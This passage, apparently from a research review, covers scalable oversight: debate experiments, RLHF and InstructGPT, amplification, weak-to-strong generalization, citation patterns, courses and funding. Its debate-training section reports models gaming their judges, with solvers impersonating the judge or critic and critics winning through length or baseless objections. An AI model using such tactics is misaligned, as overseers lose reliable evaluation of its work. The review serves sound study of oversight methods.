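|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99%, then 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88%, then 91% |
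| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100%, then 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) | 82%, then 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, then 53% |

Where debate helped, it cut the rate at which judges approved wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In training, approving a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, because it rewards the model for being wrong.

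Elasky and colleagues explain the split by whether the critic offers a "usable advantage". This requires the critic to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge to check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held for the three successful pairs and failed for the other two. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap on programming problems, so the gain did not come simply from more computing power.

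An explanation can fit five pairs of models well by luck, and Elasky and colleagues call theirs a hypothesis. They have since changed the emphasis. In May they wrote that the judge's raw ability did not predict where debate would help. In June, after adding a set of mathematics problems, they wrote in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of capability. The earlier account implies that developers should find a better critic, while the later one implies that they should find a better judge.

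Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict, and judges who saw only the critic's opening statement agreed with those who saw the full exchange in 94 to 99% of cases. The 2018 proposal gets its theoretical power from long exchanges that narrow a dispute step by step, so this experiment is better evidence for having a second model criticise an answer than for debate as Irving and colleagues described it. The experiment tested only judging, on tasks with checkable answers, and trained no models.

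### Training models by debate (2023 to 2026)

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but researchers were slow to test it for that purpose. Ansh Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early attempt at Anthropic that did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael got the first positive result in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Their debaters learned by arguing against copies of themselves about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read, and the judge became more accurate. As in the earlier tests with hidden stories, though, the debaters were assigned sides and had evidence to reveal to the judge.

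In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems without giving it the correct answers. One copy of the model wrote a solution, another copy criticised it, and a weaker model that did not change during training voted eight times on whether the solution was correct. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The baseline had no critic.

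Without a critic, the solver learned to impersonate the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such text. The judge's replies shrank from around 3,000 words to 500, and its approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held up. This is the most useful result of the experiment, because a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

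The gain in peak accuracy was small. It was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the difference:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

Debate also needed extra rules to work. In preliminary runs, critics with no word limit learned to win almost every time by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited them to between 50 and 150 words. They expect models to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. In a separate test, they rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth. It improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions quite well. This difference counts against the hope that honest debaters have a natural advantage.

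Critics also helped in other experiments, but the other results were mixed. Kenton and colleagues describe similar training runs by another group in which solutions improved, but the critic learned to fool the judge with baseless objections. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by sampling 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then favouring those that most persuaded the judge. On programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. Making the critic more persuasive as well had no measurable effect, but the main tests covered only 28 problems.

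The value of longer debates is also unsettled. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, adding a rebuttal from the solver made training more robust. Arcadia Alignment found that rebuttals raised accuracy on programming and logic problems but lowered it on formal mathematics. Both results are consistent with the finding that rebuttals don't affect a single verdict, since a rebuttal can change what a model learns over many rounds of training.

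### Judges with beliefs of their own (2025 and 2026)

People who oversee AI will often have opinions about a question in advance, unlike readers of an unfamiliar science fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI models. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. The drop after consultancy was largest among people who started with mainstream beliefs, whose accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9%.

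Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. They set up the questions so that about half the judges would start with a false belief. The debaters, copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had no private evidence. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy.

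That is a real improvement, but the debate group started ten points behind the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the p-value for that comparison was 1.0, so the data don't support the claim. A weighted vote among several people did better than single judges, reaching 65.3%.

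AI judges gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, but the drop was not statistically significant. None of the methods tried for combining several AI judges helped significantly. Developers would have to rely on AI judges for most training, because people are too slow and expensive to judge millions of debates.

Rhetoric can sway human judges too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories in which one side used jargon, fallacies, extra length or a strong first impression. Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only debates in which the tactic swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect in ordinary debates may be smaller.

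### What was known at each date

An author who cited the debate paper at the end of a given year could have known the following.

| Date | Evidence from experiments | State of the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A gain with pixels and an AI judge; no figures for debates in words | Works for perfect debaters with unlimited computing power |
| 2020 | No published gain for debates in words | Obfuscated arguments can defeat an honest debater |
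| 2022 | Two null results with people who could consult the story | As in 2020 |
| 2023 | 84% against 74% for consultancy with human debaters and a hidden story; no gain with GPT-4 debaters | Doubly-efficient debate solves the problem for checkable calculations |
| 2024 | Gains with AI debaters and a hidden story; small, unreliable gains without one; first successful training | As in 2023 |
| 2025 | People judge COVID-19 claims better; success falls as the gap in ability grows | Prover-estimator debate covers stable arguments, on average |
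| October 2026 | Gains for three of five model pairs with nothing hidden; less reward hacking in mathematics; people improve, AI judges often don't | A guarantee for every stable argument, and a proof that black-box judging allows little more |

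## Whether citation counts track results

Debate became a standard citation before anyone had shown that debates in words help a judge, so its early citations can't have depended on successful tests. Hubinger called it a major contender in 2020, and Bowman and colleagues listed it in 2022, the year of the two null results. For the other proposals too, it helps to separate how often authors cite them, how well experiments have tested them, and whether developers use them in released systems.

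### How RLHF became standard practice

The method in the 2017 human preferences paper did well on all three. Christiano and colleagues had results from the start, showing that agents could learn Atari games and simulated robotics tasks from people's comparisons. Researchers at OpenAI then applied the method to language models. By 2020 they had trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, and people preferred its summaries to human-written reference summaries.

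The method reached a product with InstructGPT, which Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022. The earlier GPT-3 had learned to continue text, and often continued an instruction instead of following it. The researchers changed this in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote examples of good responses, and GPT-3 trained on them.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. It used the same Bradley-Terry comparison as in 2017. Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairs to learn from, which is much cheaper than asking for 36 separate comparisons.
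3. The language model trained by reinforcement learning to get high scores from the reward model.

In the third step, the model's reward for giving response y to prompt x was

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives this response, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that it gave this response after the first step. The constant β sets the weight of the penalty. A response that has become ten times as likely incurs a penalty of about 2.3β. The penalty keeps the model from drifting towards strange text that exploits errors in the reward model. The 2017 agents had found such errors in Pong when they stopped getting new comparisons.

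Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default in its paid service in January 2022, and trained ChatGPT, released that November, in nearly the same way.

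Most of the research papers seem to have come after the method had produced results and then come into use. The keyword search mentioned earlier found 25 preprints on RLHF and related methods in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, a 71-fold increase, while safety preprints as a whole grew about 11-fold. The search counts papers on the topic, not citations of the 2017 paper, and it probably misses some early work because few authors used the abbreviation in 2021. Even so, the topic was still small four years after the first results.

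RLHF succeeded on tasks that people could judge. InstructGPT's contractors could read the responses and say which was better. In his February 2023 talk, three months after ChatGPT's release, Leike said he expected RLHF to start failing once tasks became too hard for people to evaluate reliably. RLHF's commercial success is therefore no evidence about the problem the 2018 proposals address.

### Partial tests of amplification and recursive reward modelling

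A revised version of *Human-AI Complementarity*, which cites work from 2026, still lists iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling among techniques "proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks". But several groups have tested parts of them.

The most ambitious test is *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), by Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI. Their model summarised short passages of a book, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. People supplied examples and comparisons for each level, and to judge a high-level summary they needed to read only the summaries below it. Wu and colleagues call this a specific case of iterated amplification, with two differences. They decided in advance how to split the task, and started training on the smallest pieces instead of the whole tree of tasks.

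Raters who had read the books judged that the model's summaries were as good as human-written ones for about 5% of the books. The other summaries often included important events but missed the wider context. Summarising a novel is a realistic task, so the statement in *Human-AI Complementarity* is too broad if partial versions count. But a book already comes divided into passages, so the experiment didn't test whether a person or model can find a good way to split an unfamiliar problem. Christiano and colleagues had also left that question open in 2018.

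Ought, a research nonprofit, worked on that question under the name *factored cognition*. In a 2023 study, its researchers split questions about scientific papers into smaller steps for a language model, looked for the steps that went wrong, and split those further. This raised accuracy from 25% to 65% on describing the placebo in a clinical trial, and from 53% to 70% on judging whether participants had kept to a treatment. The researchers found useful ways to split real tasks, but they could check the answers while improving the steps, and they didn't train a model to reproduce the combined answers, which amplification requires.

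Experiments on model-written critiques test the main assumption of recursive reward modelling, that a trained assistant can help people evaluate. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when a model suggested criticisms. In his talk, Leike said the critiques helped with summaries written by an AI or by people, and with summaries in which people had planted a subtle flaw.

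Planted flaws are useful because they provide a known answer on tasks that nobody can grade reliably. Leike described a randomised trial based on this idea, which he credited to Saunders. Researchers take a real response, make a copy with a flaw, and show each evaluator only one of the two. Some evaluators get AI help and others don't, and the researchers compare how many find the flaw. An audience member objected that an assistant might recognise that the text had been altered but not understand what was wrong with it. Leike agreed that this could be a problem. It would be a serious one if the same kind of model both planted the flaws and helped find them.

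In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT partly on bugs that contractors had inserted into code. On naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred the model's critiques to human reviewers' critiques 63% of the time. Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. *Human-AI Complementarity* counts this as a mixed result because the reviewers and AI together did not do better than the AI alone. OpenAI said it was starting to add similar critics to its RLHF labelling, which would put the first round of recursive reward modelling into use.

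The fact-checking assistant that Google DeepMind tested is another example, although the researchers don't present it as one. It learned from human demonstrations, and a reward model trained on people's preferences chose which of its outputs to show. On the 280 hardest sentences, individual accuracy rose from 67.3% to 73.3% when people saw the assistant's search results and quotations. In a follow-up that offered a bonus for accuracy, people scored 68.9% without help and 72.4% with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. How much an assistant helps may therefore depend on how hard people are already trying.

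The table shows which parts of the 2018 proposals each study covered.

| Study | Help with a hard task | Trained a model on the assisted judgements or combined answers | Several rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book summaries, 2021 | Summaries of smaller parts | Yes | Yes, up the levels of a book |
| Saunders and colleagues, 2022 | Critiques of summaries | No | No |
| Ought, 2023 | Steps that people chose and refined | No | People refined the steps repeatedly |
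| CriticGPT, 2024 | Critiques of code | No | No |
| *Human-AI Complementarity* | Search results and quotations | No | No |

Leike and colleagues worried in 2018 that small errors in one round might grow in the next. Only the book study could have shown such growth, but its task had the same form at every level. A proper test would use an assistant to train a more capable model on a different task, then use that model as the next assistant. OpenAI's Superalignment team was a natural group to try this, but the company disbanded it in May 2024 after its leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left.

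### Testing oversight with people who lack the expertise

Part of the difficulty is that researchers need to know the right answer to find out whether oversight worked. Bowman and colleagues addressed this in 2022 with *sandwiching*, which uses a model more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts check the work at the end.

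Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by letting participants only chat with the model, not retrain it, and by using answer keys instead of experts. Five people answered 100 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in specialised subjects. Five others answered 100 questions about long stories from QuALITY, with five minutes for each. People who chatted with the model did about 10 percentage points better than the model alone, and up to 36 points better than people without help.

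These figures leave out one participant from each group of five, who had done far better without help than the other four and better than the model. The exclusion makes sense because sandwiching requires people who lack the necessary skills, but it lowered the average for unaided people from about 62% to 57% on MMLU and from about 57% to 49% on QuALITY. Shifts this large show how much a result can depend on one person in such small groups.

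The experiment showed that sandwiching was practical with 2022 models. It is weaker evidence that oversight works, because Recchia and colleagues later found signs that participants had deferred to the model when they didn't know the answer. It also didn't test any of the 2018 proposals. Bowman and colleagues call chatting with the model a trivial baseline, and write of the more sophisticated techniques that "none have been proven out empirically".

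### Weak-to-strong generalization

In the 2023 study by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, small models took the place of human supervisors. A small model learned a task from correct answers and then labelled new examples, mistakes included. A much larger model trained on those labels. The researchers measured how much of the larger model's potential this brought out:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

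The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy when it trains on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, training has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied all its supervisor's mistakes would recover none of it.

On 22 language tasks, students consistently did better than their supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. Burns and colleagues then added a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's. Where student and supervisor differed most in size, this raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. A version of GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model performed almost as well as GPT-3.5.

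The results were much worse for reward modelling, where the student had to predict which of two chatbot responses people would prefer. Simple training recovered only about 10% of the gap. Reward modelling is the task closest to RLHF, and Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF might not work well for superhuman models without further improvements.

They also noted that their setup differed from the real problem. The student had already read a great deal of human writing about tasks like these, which may have made the right answers easy to bring out. Future models may also be better at imitating human mistakes than these students were at imitating a small model's. In 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that students gain more when they and their supervisors know different things. They also found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, which is a bad sign for oversight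 that relies on AI supervisors.

Weak-to-strong generalization had an easier path onto the standard lists because it came with a simple measure that other groups could try to improve. Researchers can also run a small version without recruiting participants, whereas the proposals from 2018 need people or a convincing substitute for them.

### Citations and reliability in other fields

Research on replication offers more general evidence. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) covers 80 papers in psychology, economics and general science that other researchers had tried to replicate. Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that succeeded, or about 16 more a year. Only 12% of later citations to the failed papers mentioned the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may accept weaker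 evidence when a result is interesting, though they say they can't establish this from their data.

The press release misreported 153 more citations as "153 times more", as Andrew Gelman (2024) pointed out in a blog post with the same title. He also agreed with a correspondent, Carol Ting, that whether a paper counts as replicable shouldn't depend on whether one replication attempt falls just above or below a threshold for statistical significance.

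Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, made a more technical criticism. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of the citation counts equals their mean. In their data the mean was 438 and the variance was 504,639. When the variance is so much larger than the mean, chance differences can look real under this model. But Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had used robust standard errors, which help correct for this, so the objection is weaker than it first appears.

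The choice of papers matters more. Raff found 139 papers in the data where the study reported 80, and could not work out why. The replication projects covered 18 economics papers, 21 from *Nature* and *Science*, and 100 in psychology, which add up to 139. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used only papers whose replications experts had bet on in advance. That would leave 41 in psychology, bringing the total to 80, which may explain the difference. None of Raff's six reanalyses of the larger set, two of which added medical papers, showed a citation advantage for papers that failed to replicate. The original finding may therefore depend on which psychology papers the study includes.

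Raff then modelled citations year by year, treating each field separately. He found no relationship between replication and citations in economics, psychology or social science, and a positive one in medicine. In machine learning too, papers whose results Raff could reproduce received more citations, as did papers with public code. However, he had chosen many of the machine learning papers according to his own interests. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) cites another study that links replication or code sharing to citations.

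A larger study of psychology supports the view that citation counts and results are mostly unrelated. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, found that citation counts did not predict the outcomes of 190 replication attempts, 42% of which succeeded.

Machine learning may differ because researchers often cite methods they use, and they tend to drop methods that don't work. RLHF fits this explanation well. The explanation doesn't apply to background citations of amplification, since authors who only mention a method don't find out whether it works.

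Studies also disagree about whether a failed replication reduces citations. In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) estimated a 14% fall in citations over 14 years for 228 papers. In *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, Ankel-Peters and Fiala found that critical comments in the *American Economic Review* had no effect on citations of the original papers, even when the comments identified substantive problems. In both studies, the original papers kept most of their citations, so the null results of 2022 may well have had little effect on how often authors cited debate.

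Many prominent papers also never get a test that could count against them. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* identified 89 highly cited studies and found a suitable replication for only 24. Fame doesn't guarantee a replication even in medicine, where mistakes can harm patients, so it is not surprising that nobody has fully tested recursive reward modelling.

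### Independent checks in alignment papers

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* includes a small pilot study from July 2026 of how alignment papers support their claims. Its author, Keivan Navaie, checked ten papers for five practices. Nine discussed their limitations properly. The four that reported worst-case or adversarial tests were the papers on red-teaming and robustness, where such tests are the subject, and none of the four RLHF papers reported any.

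None of the ten papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attempt to break its main claim. With only ten papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. It is also hard for a new paper to cite one, because nobody can replicate a result before it exists. Many groups have reproduced RLHF since 2017, but the original paper could not have cited them. The finding shows that authors rarely arrange outside checks before they publish, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone checks the work later.

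Navaie also scored eight influential papers, including the 2017 human preferences paper and InstructGPT, from 0 to 2 on a set of principles. Navaie writes that scores for independent verification were near zero in every group, but the accompanying table shows an average of 0.75 for the four papers on learning from preferences and 1 for the papers on interpretability and robustness. Only the red-teaming papers scored zero. The typical score in the table reflects a partial effort, such as releasing material that would help others repeat the work.

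The lack of worst-case tests is the more useful finding for RLHF. InstructGPT's 85% is an average over ordinary requests. It can justify releasing a product, but it doesn't show how the model behaves when someone tries to misuse it or when its errors are too subtle for contractors to notice.

### When a citation without results misleads

A proposal can deserve citations without any results. *Concrete Problems* named scalable oversight and set out experiments for others to try, and authors who use the term can reasonably cite the paper. The debate paper described a game clearly enough for researchers to analyse, which led them to discover obfuscated arguments and design protocols to prevent them. Authors who propose an alternative to amplification also need to cite the amplification proposal, even if it has hardly been tested, so that readers can see what is new.

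Such a citation becomes misleading when the sentence around it presents an aim as an achievement. Overman and Bayati, for example, state as fact that amplification and recursive reward modelling make hard evaluation problems simpler, when that is only what the two are meant to do. A reader who doesn't know how little the 2018 papers tested could easily think that working methods exist. Adding "aims to" would fix the problem.

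A list can mislead even when each description is accurate. Kenton and colleagues list four proposals in one sentence as if they had equal standing, although researchers have tested debate with hundreds of people and trained models with it, while nobody has tried the full version of recursive reward modelling. This does little harm in a paper that reports its own debate experiment. It could do more in a policy document or a company's safety plan, where a long list might reassure readers that several solutions are available.

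Bowman and colleagues avoided this in 2022 by saying there had been relatively little empirical work and citing two exceptions, the book summaries and Saunders and colleagues' critiques.

### Citations, tests and use compared

The citation figures below come from the earlier count of ten recent papers on scalable oversight, with rough totals where available. The last column covers only publicly described systems, since laboratories don't publish all their training methods.

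| Work | Citations | Experimental tests | Use in released systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems* | 4 of 10; about 5,000 in total | Sets out problems rather than a method to test | Does not apply |
| Human preferences | 2 of 10; over 1,000 in total | Repeated success on tasks that people can judge | Standard since 2022 |
| Debate | 10 of 10 | Many, with mixed results | None known |
| Iterated amplification | 8 of 10 | Toy problems; book summaries with a fixed way of splitting the task | None known for the full method |
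| Recursive reward modelling | 7 of 10 | Single rounds of AI assistance | OpenAI announced work on critics for labelling in 2024 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Not counted | Large gains on language tasks, small ones on reward modelling | None known |

Among the three proposals from 2018, citation counts are a poor guide to how much each has been tested. Debate has a long experimental record and the other two have only fragments of one, yet debate has 10 citations and the others have 8 and 7. Debate's small lead doesn't show that authors favor proposals with results, because it was on the standard lists before it had any results from experiments with written arguments. Its early prominence may have attracted the experimenters.

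RLHF has the best results and the widest use of these proposals, but the fewest citations in these ten papers. This is partly because the count leaves out passages that mention RLHF only as a routine technique. The papers are also about what to do when people can no longer judge a model's work, and their authors expect RLHF to fail at that point. Across all of machine learning, where many authors need a method they can use today, the 2017 RLHF paper has far more citations than its place in these ten papers suggests.

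Testing whether citations respond to results requires yearly figures rather than totals. The debate paper offers the best test, because experiments on debate produced null results in 2022 and positive ones in 2023 and 2024. Researchers could calculate the share of new oversight papers that cited it each year, before and after each set of results. If the share hardly moved, authors were probably citing debate for the idea. A fall followed by a recovery would suggest that they were paying attention to the experiments.

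## Whether the canon steers newcomers' research

All ten of the recent papers on scalable oversight counted earlier cite the 2018 debate paper, but only two train models with debate or develop its theory. The standard citations clearly affect how authors introduce their work. They may also affect what people work on, and any such effect should be largest among newcomers, who haven't yet chosen a topic. No study seems to have followed a group of newcomers from their first reading list to their first paper, but there is some evidence about what newcomers read, which projects mentors and funders offer them, and what the field goes on to publish.

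### Reading lists

Many introductory courses on alignment derive from AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course that a community group in Cambridge, England, was running by 2021. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can.) One early cohort had about 150 participants. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, compiled the readings. BlueDot Impact, which grew out of the Cambridge group, later took over the course.

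In the early 2022 version of the course, participants spent one of the seven weeks on ways to break up hard tasks so that people can supervise them. They had to read the book-summary paper by Wu and colleagues, an introduction to factored cognition, OpenAI's blog post on debate, and the amplification paper. The week before, they had read OpenAI's blog post on learning from human preferences. By late 2022, Ngo had replaced the blog post on debate with the first three sections of the debate paper and added Barnes and Christiano's post on obfuscated arguments. He described breaking up tasks as part of "the most prominent research directions in technical AGI safety". He also told participants that these methods were less well verified than most of machine learning, but that there were stronger reasons to think they might work for AGI.

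This reading list always differed somewhat from the list of standard citations. *Concrete Problems* was not required reading in early 2022, and participants learned about recursive reward modelling from the book summaries rather than from the 2018 proposal by Leike and colleagues.

Scalable oversight became a heading in the course in early 2023, a few months after Bowman and colleagues published their paper. *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, a facilitator's guide, lists one week on oversight by task decomposition, including amplification, and another on oversight by adversarial techniques, including debate. The post on obfuscated arguments had become optional, so participants could finish the course without reading the best-known objection to debate. Notes for students at a Paris run of the course that April quote the 2022 definition of scalable oversight but credit it to the 2016 paper,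 so students who relied on them would not learn that the term's meaning had changed.

BlueDot Impact then began replacing the original papers with a summary. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reports that participants liked an introductory article on scalable oversight, which BlueDot had written because it found no good alternative. A couple of facilitators were less keen on the papers and wanted something easier to read. In BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*, which dates from 2025 or later, the article is one of three main resources. The optional resources include the 2024 debate experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, but neither of the 2018 papers.

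MAIA, a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs a similar course. The core readings in its *Week 5* are the BlueDot article, a 2025 paper on monitoring a model's written reasoning, and two works on AI control. The debate and amplification papers have moved to "further readings", the last of three lists.

| Course | Place of scalable oversight | Time for main readings | The 2018 papers on debate and amplification |
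|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, early 2022 | One week of seven | 120 minutes | Amplification paper required; blog post on debate |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, late 2022 | One week of seven | 110 minutes | Both required |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, early 2023 | Two weeks of seven | 200 minutes, including red-teaming | Both on the main list |
| BlueDot Impact, 2025 or later | Part of one unit | 25 minutes, including other techniques | Neither listed |
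| MAIA, 2025 or later | One week, shared with monitoring and control | Not given | Both under further readings |

A paper probably loses most of its readers when a course moves it off the main list. Jones found that the further resources rarely had more than 20 readers each among the course participants. But that finding excludes readings that were once required, so the 2018 papers may do better than most. Some people may also have read a resource without marking it as read.

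One organisation's choices can spread to other courses. TAISI, an AI safety group in Toronto, describes its 2025 curriculum as almost a copy of BlueDot's, and *Technical AI Safety Reading List* is adapted from the original Cambridge syllabus. When several courses assign the same paper, their teachers may not have independently judged it important. Citation counts have the same problem when authors copy references from one another.

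University courses give scalable oversight less time. A Stanford course on AI safety in autumn 2024 had one lecture on it, the last of the term. *AI Safety and Alignment*, the syllabus of another short course, covers it in a day on alignment methods and evaluation, alongside RLHF, Constitutional AI and weak-to-strong generalization. That day's practical exercise is on RLHF and Constitutional AI, and interpretability has a session the next day.

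The courses have therefore changed faster than the citations. The MAIA course outline still includes debate, but students are more likely to learn about it from a summary or a later experiment than from the original 2018 paper. If they later write about oversight, they will probably cite that paper anyway, because the papers they build on cite it.

### Projects and funding

BlueDot's course ends with a project, which gives participants a chance to turn their reading into research. In the March 2024 round, 74% attended the last discussion session and 36% submitted a project. Jones doesn't report how many of the projects were about oversight. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer who took a later round reports that the unit on interpretability was the one that changed what they were working on. The course can evidently change someone's direction, but here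 the change was towards a subject that none of the core papers proposes.

Many newcomers next take up a fellowship. MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, has said its average scholar should already have completed the alignment course. The courses and fellowships therefore form a route into the field, but fellows' choice of research also depends on who is available to supervise them. According to MATS's *Winter 2024*, the programme had 63 fellows and 20 mentors, and its research areas included interpretability, evaluations, scalable oversight and control.

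MATS's *Summer 2026* describes one large group of mentors who pitch projects to the fellows. Fellows may also pitch their own, and the programme then matches people by their interests. The areas on offer include control, scalable oversight, models' internal workings, model welfare and security. In another group, at the Alignment Research Center, mentor and fellow choose a project together, based on the center's goals and the fellow's preferences. Scalable oversight is offered in both years, but without a count of projects by topic, it is unclear how many fellows choose it.

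Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research and listed 21 areas. Seven were about making models' workings more transparent. None was scalable oversight itself, although one concerned models that trick their human raters. The call mentioned debate under control evaluations, as a method to stress-test against a misaligned model. Open Philanthropy said that its choice of areas was biased towards those its grant evaluators knew well.

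A researcher working on debate objected publicly that the call included little on how to build a system that does what its developer intends, and in particular little on oversight methods used to train models. The same researcher conceded that this work often needs near-frontier models, a lot of computing power and the software to run reinforcement learning on them, so it suits large laboratories better than universities and gives a funder fewer papers for its money. Another researcher replied that if debate really improved the feedback models train on, companies would adopt it for commercial reasons, so safety funders needn't speed that up. The first researcher expected that getting debate to work would take many fiddly design decisions and expensive experiments, which companies might not bother with.

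The other call came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. Many of the project's alignment questions were about scalable oversight and debate. The institute said some areas had more detail because its own teams and collaborators had worked on them, not because they mattered more. It also said it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the field underrated. Both statements can be true of debate, which few people work on even though it is widely cited.

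Geoffrey Irving, first author of the debate paper, is chief scientist of UK AISI, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The research agenda of the institute's alignment team includes plans to fund theoretical work on debate, partly to solve the obfuscated arguments problem. Here a core proposal clearly influences what a funder asks for, but this may owe more to the expertise of Irving and his colleagues than to the paper's status as a standard citation.

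A call also doesn't determine what a funder ends up supporting. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, from which the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. It describes three of the winners:

- A non-profit is building an AI in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- A group of economists is studying the rules and incentives around AI systems.
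- Two researchers at Stanford are trying to make the results of training more predictable.

Only the checking component resembles the oversight proposals, but the three examples were chosen to show the programme's range, so they don't show how many of the 60 involve debate. The call also won't influence newcomers regularly. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

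### What the field publishes

If the canon determined what researchers work on, scalable oversight should make up a large share of what they publish. The best figures come from a July 2026 survey of all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. A language model used titles and abstracts to identify 2,328 AI safety papers and assign each of them to one of 17 subfields.

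| Subfield | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% |
| Eleven other subfields | 267 | 11.5% |

Scalable oversight comes sixth, with a quarter as many papers as interpretability. Silva's study of ten conferences found a similar share, 5.2%. The two results aren't fully independent, since both rely on language models reading titles and abstracts. Both could also miscount oversight papers, because researchers use "scalable oversight" in conflicting ways. The researcher who objected to Open Philanthropy's call would like everyone to stop using the term. Even so, scalable oversight would need several times as many papers to be the leading subfield.

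The early courses give a rough idea of what people would work on if their choices followed their reading. Scalable oversight had one week of seven in 2022, or 14%, and two weeks in early 2023, or 29%, but it makes up 7% of papers. Interpretability had half a week in early 2022 and a full week later that year, and it makes up 28% of papers. About three quarters of the safety papers in the survey date from 2025 and 2026, so people who took those courses had time to publish.

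A more generous count combines scalable oversight with research on alignment training, which includes work that builds on the 2017 human preferences paper. Together they account for 621 papers, or 27% of the total. But many people study RLHF simply because companies use it, so attributing all this work to the canon would overstate its influence.

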